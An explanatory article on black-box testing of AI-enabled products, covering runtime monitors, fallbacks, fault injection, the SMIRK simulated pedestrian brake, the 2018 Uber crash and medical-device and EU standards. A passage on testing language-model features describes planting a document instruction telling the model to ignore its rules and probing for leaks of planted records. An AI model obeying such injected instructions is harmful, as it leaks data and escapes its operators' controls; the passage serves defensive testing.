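# Black-box system testing of AI-enabled software: verifying risk controls and safe handling of unseen inputs

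## What is black-box system testing when part of the software is learned?

Black-box system testing checks a complete software product through its inputs and outputs alone, without using the source code or any other knowledge of the internals. The tester puts the product in a situation, records what it does and compares the result with the requirements. The method predates modern machine learning and was developed for software in which programmers wrote every rule. Many products now contain a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour developers fit to data instead of writing it as rules, such as the pedestrian detector in a car or the language model behind a chatbot. Testers still use the same procedure on these products, but several assumptions behind the older practice no longer hold.

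### A braking system and its parts

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the design, code and safety argument of a small product of this kind. SMIRK is an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians. It runs in a driving simulator, and its makers warn against using it in a real car. A radar tracks objects ahead, and the system calculates the time to collision, which is the number of seconds until the car and an object meet if neither changes speed or direction. When that time drops below four seconds, a neural network checks whether the camera picture shows a pedestrian where the radar found the object. A further check rejects pictures that do not resemble the training data. If the network detects a pedestrian and the picture passes this check, the braking module applies the brakes at full force.

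The model is the neural network. The software around it does the tracking, arithmetic, rejecting and braking. The product consists of the model, this software, the sensors and the brakes, and it works alongside a driver who can also brake.

A *risk control*, or mitigation, is a measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe. A *runtime monitor* is a component that checks inputs or outputs while the system is in use and can reject them. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar pictures is a runtime monitor. Borg and colleagues call it a safety cage, and other writers call such a monitor a supervisor or guardrail. A *fallback* is what the system does when it does not rely on the learned component, such as refusing, stopping or handing over to a person. SMIRK's fallback is to leave the braking to the driver.

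The *operational design domain* is the conditions under which the maker specifies that the system works; SMIRK's covers pedestrians on country roads. An *out-of-distribution input* is one unlike the learned component's training data. An input can fall inside the operational design domain and still be out of distribution. For example, a road worker in reflective clothing may well walk along a country road, and the training pictures may contain nobody dressed that way. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, states that models in use are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data.

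### Levels of testing

Testers usually start with the small parts and work up. *Unit testing* checks one part by itself. For example, the time-to-collision function must return two seconds when given a distance of 40 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second. *Integration testing* checks that the parts exchange data correctly, for instance that the camera picture reaches the network in the right format and that the braking module reads the network's output properly. *System testing* checks the whole product against its requirements, such as SMIRK's top requirement that it brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. *Acceptance testing* checks, under conditions close to real use, whether the product suits the customer's purpose.

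The *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) keeps all of these levels for products with a learned component and adds two. Input data testing examines the data that goes into training and later into the product. Model testing runs the model on labelled examples that the developers kept out of training and counts the errors. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), a study of self-driving software, likens model testing to unit testing because the model is tested by itself.

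According to ISTQB, system testers should also confirm that the model performs as well inside the product as it did alone, especially if developers have compressed the network. They should also measure how long the complete product takes to deliver an answer.

The same test levels apply to products with no moving parts. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) assigns unit tests to the guardrail functions and to the code that assembles prompts for the language model. At the integration level, testers use batches of questions to check factual accuracy, policy compliance, privacy and bias whenever someone changes the model version or the configuration, and a bad result blocks the release. System tests run whole scenarios, sometimes alongside the existing way of working for comparison.

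*Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) found a large literature on testing the model by itself but little on testing the integrated product or the product in service. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) links this narrow focus on the model to failures in integration, deployment and operation.

### Black, white and grey boxes

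At each level, testers can make more or less use of the software's internals. In *white-box testing*, the tester uses the internals to design or judge the tests. With ordinary code, that might mean choosing inputs until every branch of the program has run. Neural networks have no such branches, so researchers have proposed substitutes like neuron coverage, the share of the network's neurons whose output exceeds a set threshold during testing. ISTQB cautions that high coverage does not guarantee good behaviour on real-world variations, because a network can produce the right activations for the wrong reasons. In *black-box testing*, the tester works from the requirements and the outputs.

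*Grey-box testing* falls between black-box and white-box testing, but definitions of it vary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for limited access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and "white-box" for full access, including the ability to retrain the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to a product's logs, prompts and configuration but nothing from inside the model. A test report that uses only the term "grey-box" therefore leaves unclear what the testers had access to.

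A tester may have to treat a learned model as a black box. A company that builds a product on a model it bought, or one that a supplier hosts, can usually read its own code and logs but can only send inputs to the model and collect the outputs. An outside regulator often lacks even the logs. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) give trade secrets and privacy as suppliers' reasons for limiting access, and point out that even query access can let an outsider reconstruct features of a model or extract its training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside assessors' access to the most advanced models is at the developer's discretion and is often black-box only. A few evaluators embedded in AI companies now have much deeper access, but most independent auditors do not.

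Deeper access also helps more with some questions than with others. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits with varying amounts of access, data and computing power. Access to the internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false answer. Additional queries and computing power helped more than internal access in estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people.

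Car safety testing shows that testers can measure how a system behaves without access to its internals. In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reported a test of pedestrian braking in three 2023 models, the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Researchers drove each car at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy that crossed its path in the dark. They varied the dummy's clothing and the street lighting, and measured how much each car slowed before reaching the dummy.

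### What ordinary testing takes for granted

A conventional test needs an expected result. For ordinary code, that result comes from a specification, which programmers turn into rules and testers turn into test cases. Developers use learned components for tasks where nobody has written such rules, such as recognizing a pedestrian from pixels. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) states that learned components therefore have no complete specification and that the expected output is unknown for most inputs. Testers call this difficulty the test oracle problem.

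Developers can specify only a rate of correct answers or errors for a learned component. SMIRK's network must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy, and within 50 metres it may miss no more than 7% of them. One missed pedestrian therefore does not show that the network violates these requirements, whereas one wrong answer from the time-to-collision function proves a defect.

Ordinary testing also assumes that software treats similar inputs similarly. A tester divides the inputs into groups, tries one or two from each group and at its edges, and assumes the rest would give similar results. This assumption can fail badly for learned components. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe work from 2013 in which researchers changed a classifier's answer by altering pictures too slightly for people to notice. Those alterations were deliberate, but the IIHS results show uneven behaviour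 under ordinary changes of light and clothing. The table gives the average speed reduction for two of the cars on low beams, where 100% means a full stop before the dummy.

| Car and added street lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
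| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

With the dummy in white, the Honda did better under 10 lux than under 20. The Mazda slowed more for black clothing than for a reflective jacket under the brighter light, and the reverse was true under the dimmer light. A tester who had tried only the darkest and brightest settings could not have predicted the results at the middle one. The Subaru stopped in time in every trial but one. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, the journal article behind the report, suggest that the sensors may be inadequate or the detection algorithms "too brittle", but they could not determine which by testing from the outside.

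The column for reflective strips also suggests that averages can hide failures in particular conditions. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for a dummy wearing the strips, which are on the limbs and joints and resemble those road workers wear. Yet the Honda had earned the second-best rating, "advanced", in the institute's standard night-time test, where the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, but earlier IIHS research found that pedestrian braking systems, which cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, made a negligible difference on dark roads.

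If one test picture in a hundred shows a person in reflective strips, a detector can miss every such person and still score 99%. Developers often report *precision*, the share of reported pedestrians who are real, and *recall*, the share of real pedestrians that the detector reports, but these are also averages. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety score for the perception software of cars, notes that systems that score high on both can still make errors that lead to severe accidents. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023) adds that performance figures from training carry over to operation only if the training data represent the conditions of use.

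### Why the accuracy of the model is not the safety of the product

An accuracy score counts errors, but whether an error causes harm depends on how the rest of the product handles it. Suppose SMIRK's network mistakes a signpost for a pedestrian. If the signpost is not on a collision course, the car will not brake and the mistake is harmless. If it is, the runtime monitor may still reject the image. Missing a pedestrian in a single frame may also be harmless, because the network processes at least ten frames a second and its requirements allow one miss in five consecutive frames.

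Errors that get through differ in their consequences. In their hazard analysis of SMIRK, Borg and colleagues judged missing a pedestrian to be more severe than braking hard for one who does not exist, but the driver can often correct a miss by braking. False braking can also kill, and the driver has practically no chance to counteract it. An accuracy score would count each as one error. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) accordingly scores an object's relevance and the time taken to detect it as well as detection quality, since late detection leaves fewer possible manoeuvres.

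Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, measured how far the two kinds of result diverge. They took three publicly available networks that steer a car from camera pictures. In offline testing, they fed each network a fixed sequence of pictures and computed its mean absolute error:

MAE = (|θ₁ − θ̂₁| + … + |θₙ − θ̂ₙ|) / n

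Here θᵢ is the correct steering angle for picture i and θ̂ᵢ is the network's prediction. In online testing, the same networks steered a simulated car, so each prediction moved the car and determined the next picture. The study covered more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation.

Every large prediction error in the offline tests corresponded to a severe safety violation online, but many online violations occurred without any large prediction error because small errors accumulated. A slightly wrong steering angle puts the car slightly out of position, the next image is taken from that position, and the drift grows. Offline tests miss this because they use a fixed sequence of images, which the network's outputs can't change. The researchers then looked for conditions under which offline tests could replace online tests, which take more resources, but found none where the two agreed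 with a probability above 71%. These networks controlled the steering directly, with no safeguard to correct mistakes, so the finding that large errors always led to violations may not apply to a product with risk controls. The finding about small errors is more likely to apply to any system whose outputs affect its next inputs.

A correct output can also come too late to be useful. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The system classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her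 path. The system did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact.

Other design choices then used up the remaining time. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because it was concerned about false alarms, and it had ruled out hard braking when that could only reduce the force of a crash, not prevent it. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off while Uber's system drove. The fallback was the human operator, who was looking down at her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been paying attention.

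Several of the changes Uber made afterwards did not depend on classifying objects more accurately. The software now kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and it braked hard even when braking could only lessen the impact. Uber also left Volvo's braking system switched on and put a second operator back in the car.

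## How does a test show that a risk control works?

To test a risk control, a tester starts with a particular harm and creates the situation in which the control should act. The tester then compares what the whole product does with a limit that the maker wrote down beforehand, and records a pass or a fail.

### From hazard to verdict

An invented example is hospital software that sorts chest X-rays into "urgent" and "routine". Radiologists read urgent X-rays within an hour and routine ones the next day. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. One hazard here is a "routine" label on the X-ray of a patient with a collapsed lung, whose treatment would then start a day late. A possible cause is a badly framed X-ray that cuts off the top of the lung, where the escaped air often collects. As a risk control, the maker adds a runtime monitor that rejects badly framed X-rays. As a fallback, the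 rejected X-rays go to radiologists without a label, to be read within an hour.

A requirement such as "the monitor shall reliably reject unsuitable pictures" contains nothing a tester can measure, so the maker has to replace it with rates, conditions and time limits. The table shows the steps from the hazard to a verdict, using made-up figures.

| Step | Entry for the X-ray sorter |
|---|---|
| Hazard | "Routine" label on the X-ray of a patient with a collapsed lung |
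| Cause | Picture cuts off the top of the lung |
| Risk control | Monitor rejects badly framed pictures; these go on the one-hour list |
| Requirement | Monitor rejects at least 95% of badly framed pictures and at most 3% of well-framed ones; every rejected picture reaches the one-hour list within 60 seconds |
| Test case | Send 400 badly framed and 1,000 well-framed pictures through the complete product in random order |
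| Verdict | Fail: monitor rejected 388 badly framed pictures (97%) and 21 well-framed ones (2.1%), but three rejected pictures took longer than 60 seconds |

The monitor met both required rates, but the product failed because three pictures reached the list late. The defect is probably in the ordinary software that moves pictures between lists, so a test of the monitor alone would have missed it. The 12 badly framed pictures that got past the monitor also need checking. The model may have labelled most of them correctly, and only those wrongly labelled "routine" matter for this hazard.

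Engineers call the links between these entries *traceability*. ISO 14971, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for managing medical device risks, requires manufacturers to keep a file that links each hazard to its risk analysis, the verification of its controls and the remaining risk. The file lets a reviewer find hazards that no test covers, and lets the manufacturer see which tests to repeat after changing the monitor.

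ISO's *Medical devices* (2026) is a guide to applying ISO 14971 to devices with a learned component. Its final draft advises makers to set acceptance criteria at the start of development, because test results could otherwise influence them. A maker who had already seen the three late pictures might be tempted to raise the limit to 90 seconds. The draft also distinguishes these criteria from the criteria for acceptable risk. A monitor can meet its 95% criterion while the remaining risk is too high, such as in a hospital whose portable X-ray machine produces many badly framed pictures.

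A test result also applies only to the version of the product tested. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), asks manufacturers to report any differences between the model they tested and the model they release, and to assess how these could affect safety. The agency wants to be sure that nobody adjusted the model to suit the test data.

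### Implemented and effective

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to verify that they have implemented each risk control and, separately, that it is effective. For the X-ray sorter, verifying implementation means confirming that the released version contains the monitor, that the hospital's settings leave it on, and that a rejected picture goes to the right list. A few pictures may be enough for this. Verifying effectiveness means finding out whether the monitor and the fallback reduce the number of patients who wait too long. This requires many pictures, including ones the model gets wrong, and evidence that radiologists read the list within the hour.

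In the Uber crash in Tempe, one risk control was missing and another was ineffective. Volvo's emergency braking was switched off. The operator was in place but distracted, and an inspector using a checklist would still have marked her as present.

How a tester verifies that a risk control is effective depends on the type of control. ISO 14971 gives first priority to safe design, then to protective measures such as alarms, then to information and training for users. If a data field is designed to reject impossible ages, a tester can check it by entering some. An on-screen warning works only if people notice it and act on it, so testing it has to involve people. ISO's final draft suggests usability evaluation to check that a person overseeing the device can intervene effectively. The FDA draft likewise treats tests with users as a way to assess risk controls.

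Controls built into the training are harder to verify from outside. Suppose the maker of the X-ray sorter adds pictures of children to the training data because the model made too many mistakes on them. A black-box tester can measure the error rate on children but would need development records to confirm that the maker added the pictures. NSF's *Challenges at the Intersection of Medical Device Software and Machine Learning*, an article from a testing and consulting organization, argues that poor records can also prevent meaningful testing of a control's effectiveness. This seems too strong for a control outside the model, such as the framing monitor, because a tester can count what it rejects. But without records the maker may not know why the model fails, and so may pick the wrong control.

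ISO's draft describes one effectiveness test that needs no access to the model. To check a control against demographic bias in a diagnostic system, the tester submits a patient's record and notes the diagnosis. The tester then changes only the patient's age or gender, resubmits the record and compares the two diagnoses. Because some conditions depend on age or sex, a different diagnosis doesn't prove bias, and someone with medical knowledge has to judge the differences.

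### Triggering the control on purpose

An ordinary test may rarely trigger a risk control. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, a test with 1,000 ordinary X-rays will include about ten errors for the monitor to catch, and perhaps no broken cables or overloaded servers. A clean run then shows that the model and hardware performed well during the test, but provides almost no evidence about the control.

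Testers therefore use *fault injection*, deliberately introducing a fault and observing how the product responds. This fits a long-standing expectation in US device regulation. The FDA draft repeats a 1996 passage under which manufacturers should identify hazards "in both normal and fault conditions".

The most direct way to test a risk control is to intercept the model's output and replace it with a wrong one, for example by changing "urgent" to "routine" or deleting a pedestrian from the list of detected objects. Testers can also cut off sensor data by unplugging a camera, or freeze the camera on its last picture. A frozen picture is harder for many monitors to detect because data of the right size and format keep arriving.

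A tester can delay the model's answer by five seconds and see whether the product waits, reuses an old answer or switches to the fallback. To test other parts of the product, the tester can send malformed inputs, such as an empty file, an upside-down X-ray or a weight in pounds when the software uses kilograms. If the product uses a language model, the tester can also substitute a paragraph of text where the surrounding program requires a number.

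Replacing the model's output requires a connection inside the product, so this part of the test is not strictly black-box, even if the tester judges the result from outside. A tester without such a connection can still cover the lens, cut the network, upload a damaged file or submit inputs that the model got wrong in earlier tests.

Injected errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Labels swapped at random will include many obvious mistakes, whereas a trained model's mistakes may cluster in dim or blurred pictures that the monitor also handles badly. Fault injection is therefore good evidence of what happens after a monitor detects a fault, but weaker evidence of how many real errors it will detect.

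To measure the detection rate, testers can first collect real errors by running the model by itself on a large set of labelled images, which usually takes little effort. At an error rate of 1%, the model will misread about 1,000 of 100,000 X-rays, and testers can then run those 1,000 through the complete product. They have to use images that the developers did not use to build or tune the monitor. ISO's draft also allows synthetic data for checking whether a control is effective, but the result then depends on how closely the synthetic cases resemble real ones.

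### From detection to recovery

After introducing a fault, the tester checks whether the product detects it and whether the user finds out. An entry in an internal log does not help a radiologist who is looking at a wrong label. In its draft, ISO warns about devices that fail "silently", without alerting the user, because such failures can remain undetected.

Detection also has to come early enough. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second loses its camera signal when an obstacle is 50 metres ahead. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop. That leaves 25 metres, or 1.25 seconds, before the brakes must take hold. If the monitor waits one second before reporting the loss and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels 26 metres before it starts braking and hits the obstacle at about 4 metres per second. Each delay might look acceptable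 when that part is tested alone, so the tester has to time the full sequence from signal loss to braking.

The fallback can be dangerous too. Stopping a car is reasonable in a car park but not in the fast lane of a motorway. The X-ray sorter's fallback adds pictures to a list that radiologists must read within an hour, and it will fail if a network fault sends a whole day's pictures there at once. A test with one rejected picture would not reveal this problem. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to consider risks that arise from their risk controls.

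The tester then removes the fault and watches the recovery. The product should return to normal operation once good data arrive again, without switching back and forth or acting on old data. It also has to handle whatever arrived during the fault, such as unsorted X-rays. Recovery can also mean rolling back to an earlier version of the software after a bad update. For that case, ISO's draft suggests simulating the rollback, verifying that the restored version performs as specified and checking that no risk has increased.

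Finally, the tester runs the product without serious faults and counts how often the control acts needlessly. This test should include harmless disturbances, such as a single missing camera frame. Needless activation can cause harm directly, as false braking by SMIRK can, and it can lead people to weaken the control, as Uber did with its one-second pause before emergency braking.

### The arithmetic of two layers

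A model and a monitor together form two layers of protection. If *p* is the share of inputs on which the model is wrong and *c* is the share of those errors that the monitor catches, then

remaining error rate = p × (1 − c)

If a model is wrong on 1% of inputs and a monitor catches 90% of those errors, the rate of uncaught errors is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1% of inputs.

The result holds only if *c* was measured on this model's own errors. The maker may have measured the 90% on something else, such as artificially blurred pictures. The monitor may do much worse on the inputs the model gets wrong, because both work from the same picture and may have been trained on the same data. If the monitor catches only half of the model's actual errors, the remaining rate is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%, five times as high as with 90%. Separate scores of 99% for the model and 90% for the monitor would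 not reveal this, so the tester has to run both on the same inputs and count the cases in which both fail.

False alarms add a cost. The next table assumes that the monitor also rejects 2% of the model's correct outputs.

| Per 10,000 inputs | Monitor catches 90% of errors | Monitor catches 50% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs from the model | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs that the monitor rejects | 90 | 50 |
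| Wrong outputs that get through | 10 | 50 |
| Correct outputs that the monitor rejects | 198 | 198 |
| Share of rejections that were real errors | 31% | 20% |

Even the better monitor rejects about 2.2 correct outputs for every error it catches, because correct outputs are much more common than errors. If the fallback always prevents the harm, this monitor is worth having when a wrong output does more than 2.2 times as much harm as a needless fallback. For the weaker monitor, the ratio is about four.

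The X-ray sorter easily meets either requirement, since a needless rejection takes a few minutes of a radiologist's time and a missed collapsed lung can kill the patient. A car whose fallback is hard braking does not, because at ten pictures a second it processes 10,000 inputs in 17 minutes, and a car that braked 198 times in that period for no reason would be undrivable. Designers of such systems usually require several consecutive alarms before the car acts, which leaves less time for braking.

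An imperfect fallback adds more failures. Suppose it fails once in every 20 uses. With the better monitor, 10 errors still get through, and the fallback mishandles about 4.5 of the 90 errors that the monitor caught and about 9.9 of the 198 correct outputs that it flagged by mistake. The product now fails about 24 times in 10,000, more than twice the number of missed errors, and false alarms account for most of the increase.

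### What standards and laws require

The main standards and laws require makers to test their systems and verify their risk controls, but mostly let makers choose the method and the pass mark.

IEC 62304 is the basic standard for the life cycle of medical software. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation, it requires system tests to verify the software requirements but doesn't prescribe a method. The manufacturer has to specify the method in its development plan. The institute recommends black-box tests, because software requirements should describe behaviour visible from outside. It also criticizes many manufacturers for just having someone click through the application, which regularly causes problems in audits. NSF notes that IEC 62304 does not cover the software developers use to prepare data and train a model, because that software never becomes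 part of the device.

In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, its guide to machine learning in medical devices. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) calls it the first technical specification to describe machine learning risks in the terms of medical risk management, and notes that it adds no requirements to ISO 14971. In the final draft, the clause on verifying risk controls includes tests for bias and for returning to an earlier version, but gives no detection rate, number of trials or list of faults to inject. According to its abstract (ISO, 2026), the published edition does not apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI.

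The FDA's January 2025 guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put finalizing it on its second-priority list in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027. Even a final version would be a recommendation, not a legal requirement.

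The draft is more specific about measuring a device's performance than about testing its risk controls. In it, the FDA asks for confidence intervals on all performance estimates and for separate results by sex, age and other characteristics. It also suggests that data from at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. The agency asks manufacturers to explain which control addresses each risk and refers them to ISO 14971 and related standards. Guidance on generative AI is at an earlier stage. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August, and Taylor lists draft guidance on generative AI among the agency's priorities for the coming year.

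Outside medicine, the most general document is ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), which applies to AI systems in any industry. It builds on ISO's existing software testing standards, whose processes and documentation rules testers must follow. Testers list the risks, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, rank them and choose tests accordingly. If the main worry is the model's performance, they test the model by itself. If the system can change its behaviour while in use, they keep testing it in use. According to the document, testing is sometimes the wrong response to a risk, and treating one risk can create or increase another.

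Three companion parts cover more specialized methods, but they were less advanced at their last recorded stages:

- ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* covers verification and validation, including simulation and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of a system. A second draft reached the approval stage in February 2026.
- ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* covers red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers. It was a newly registered project in April 2025.
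- ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* covers systems that generate text in response to prompts. It is also a registered project, for which a working group has prepared a draft.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test systems classified as high-risk before putting them on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the intended purpose. The Act does not specify these metrics or thresholds, so providers must choose them before testing. Article 15 requires the systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers can use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve this resilience, but the article does not specify how to test whether a backup works. It leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the European Commission is supposed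 to encourage.

The two articles do not apply directly to cars, for which the EU has separate approval rules. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers can find the date for their product in the current consolidated text.

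### Tests for features built on language models

Makers of regulated software that contains a language model have the least official guidance. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, from January 2026, proposes tests for six risks: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security leaks, bias, instability after changes, and misuse. It assigns each test to one or more of three layers of the product: the guardrails, the software that assembles prompts and retrieves documents, and the surrounding application. This gives a tester who finds a failure some idea where to look for the cause.

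Several of the tests trigger a control on purpose. To test privacy controls, testers plant fictitious names and record numbers in the documents that the assistant can search, then try to get the assistant to reveal them. Any planted name that appears where it should not is a clear failure, and the test puts no real patient's data at risk. Testers also hide an instruction in a document telling the model to ignore its rules, and the product passes only if it disregards the instruction. To test controls on out-of-scope advice, they ask for a diagnosis from an assistant meant only to explain how the software works. The assistant should refuse or redirect the user.

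Other tests rely on comparison. To test factual accuracy, experts write reference answers to typical questions, and a program checks that the assistant's answers contain the required facts, such as the permitted dates for a patient's visit in a clinical trial. To test for bias, testers change only the age, gender or ethnicity in a question and compare the answers. To test stability, they rerun a fixed set of important cases after each change to the system, including its document collection. The wording of the answers may change, but a refusal weaker than before counts as a failure. To test for misuse, people or programs search for new attacks, and testers turn the successful ones into repeatable test cases.

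Some of the suggested automatic checks provide only weak evidence that a control works. One looks for typical refusal phrases and disclaimers and for the absence of forbidden words. An assistant could open with a disclaimer, suggest a diagnosis in words not on the list, and still pass. The framework reserves nuanced cases for expert review, but experts can read only a sample of the answers.

The paper on the framework also reports no test results. According to its abstract, it includes a case study of an assistant in a clinical research platform, but it gives only examples of how that assistant could fail, not how many failures the tests caught. It does not prescribe metrics or thresholds either, but strongly recommends that organizations define their own and decide in advance which results will block a release. A company that adopts the framework therefore has to decide, for example, how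 many of 200 requests for a diagnosis its assistant may answer before it cancels the release. The UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards similarly begin with a written statement of what the safeguard must achieve.

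## What does such a test campaign look like in practice?

Borg and colleagues developed SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake described earlier, in a two-year Swedish research project with several engineering companies. They published its code, training pictures, requirements, test cases and known errors, and believed that nobody had documented a driver-assistance system with a learned component so completely before. RISE, the research institute responsible for SMIRK, offers the code under an open-source licence, and the data set has its own page, AI Sweden's *SMIRK and moreSMIRK datasets*. SMIRK dates from 2022 and its network is small, so readers can infer little about current cars from its error rates. It is a useful example because outsiders can check its developers' conclusions against their numbers, and in several places the two do not agree.

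### From radar signal to braking

The team kept the operational design domain very narrow. SMIRK has to work on a single-lane country road between open fields, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h and with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, SMIRK sends the latest camera picture to the detector, a standard network called YOLOv5s with about 7.5 million adjustable values. The detector draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian and gives the box a confidence score. SMIRK ignores boxes that score below 0.448. The team chose this threshold to allow about one false detection per thousand development pictures.

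The runtime monitor then examines the contents of the box. Its main part is an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a picture and tries to rebuild it. SMIRK's autoencoder squeezes each picture into 1,024 numbers, about 3% of its original size. During training it learns to rebuild the kinds of picture it receives, so it usually rebuilds unfamiliar ones less accurately. The monitor measures the difference as a mean squared error:

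reconstruction error = ((x₁ − x′₁)² + … + (xₙ − x′ₙ)²) / n

Here xᵢ is a value in the original picture, x′ᵢ is the corresponding value in the rebuilt picture, and n is the number of values. If the error exceeds 0.004, the monitor rejects the object. Otherwise, a few fixed rules check that the detection is physically plausible (for example, that the pedestrian is not flying) before the car brakes.

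At first the team gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone on the road barely affected the error because the background filled most of the image. The final version uses only the contents of the detector's bounding box, stretched to the proportions of an average pedestrian. The team also decided that a rejected object stays rejected, whatever later images show.

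The monitor is meant to prevent *ghost braking*, which is emergency braking for something other than a pedestrian. But if it raises a false alarm and rejects a real pedestrian, the system misses that pedestrian, which is the other main hazard.

### Keeping some pedestrians out of development

The simulator's catalogue provided eight human figures and five basic shapes. Scripts moved each human figure past a stationary car in 616 ways, varying the speed, direction and distance, and moved each shape past it in 20 ways. The camera recorded ten pictures a second. The team then divided the figures and shapes among three sets of pictures.

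| Purpose | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Developers' own tests | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Independent verification | Woman in business clothes, boy, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Splitting the pictures by figure makes the test harder than splitting them at random. Pictures a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so a random split would have put near-copies of the training pictures into the test. The company Semcon led the model's development, and engineers from another partner, Infotiv, who had taken no part in that work, led the verification.

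To score a detection, the testers compared the detector's box with the true box the simulator recorded. They divided the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and counted the detection as correct if the result was at least 0.5. A box that fits less well counts as a *false positive*, even if it contains a pedestrian. Braking for that pedestrian could still be right, so a false positive in these picture tests does not always mean ghost braking.

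### What the monitor gained and what it cost

The next table compares the detector alone with the detector and autoencoder together.

| Measure | Limit | Developers' tests: detector alone | Developers' tests: with monitor | Verification: detector alone | Verification: with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
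| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Correct detections, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Five-picture sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% (see below) | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false positives in both sets, so SMIRK needed the monitor to meet its requirements. In the verification pictures, the monitor reduced the false positives within 80 m from 330 to 23. It rejected every basic shape, and the remaining 23 false positives were poorly fitting boxes around people.

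The monitor also discarded 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, nine for every false positive it removed. The developers' own tests had shown only 20 additional misses, so if the project had stopped there, its results would have shown a monitor that removed nearly all false positives and very few correct detections.

The false-positive rate also depends heavily on the mix of pictures. Only about 5,900 of the 158,066 verification pictures within 80 m contained no pedestrian. Judging by the separate counts for people, almost all of the 307 false positives that the monitor removed were objects. The detector alone mistook an object for a pedestrian in about 5% of the pictures without one, although its false-positive rate over all pictures was only 0.21%. A country road normally has far more objects than pedestrians, so the 0.21% figure could understate how often the monitor will be needed.

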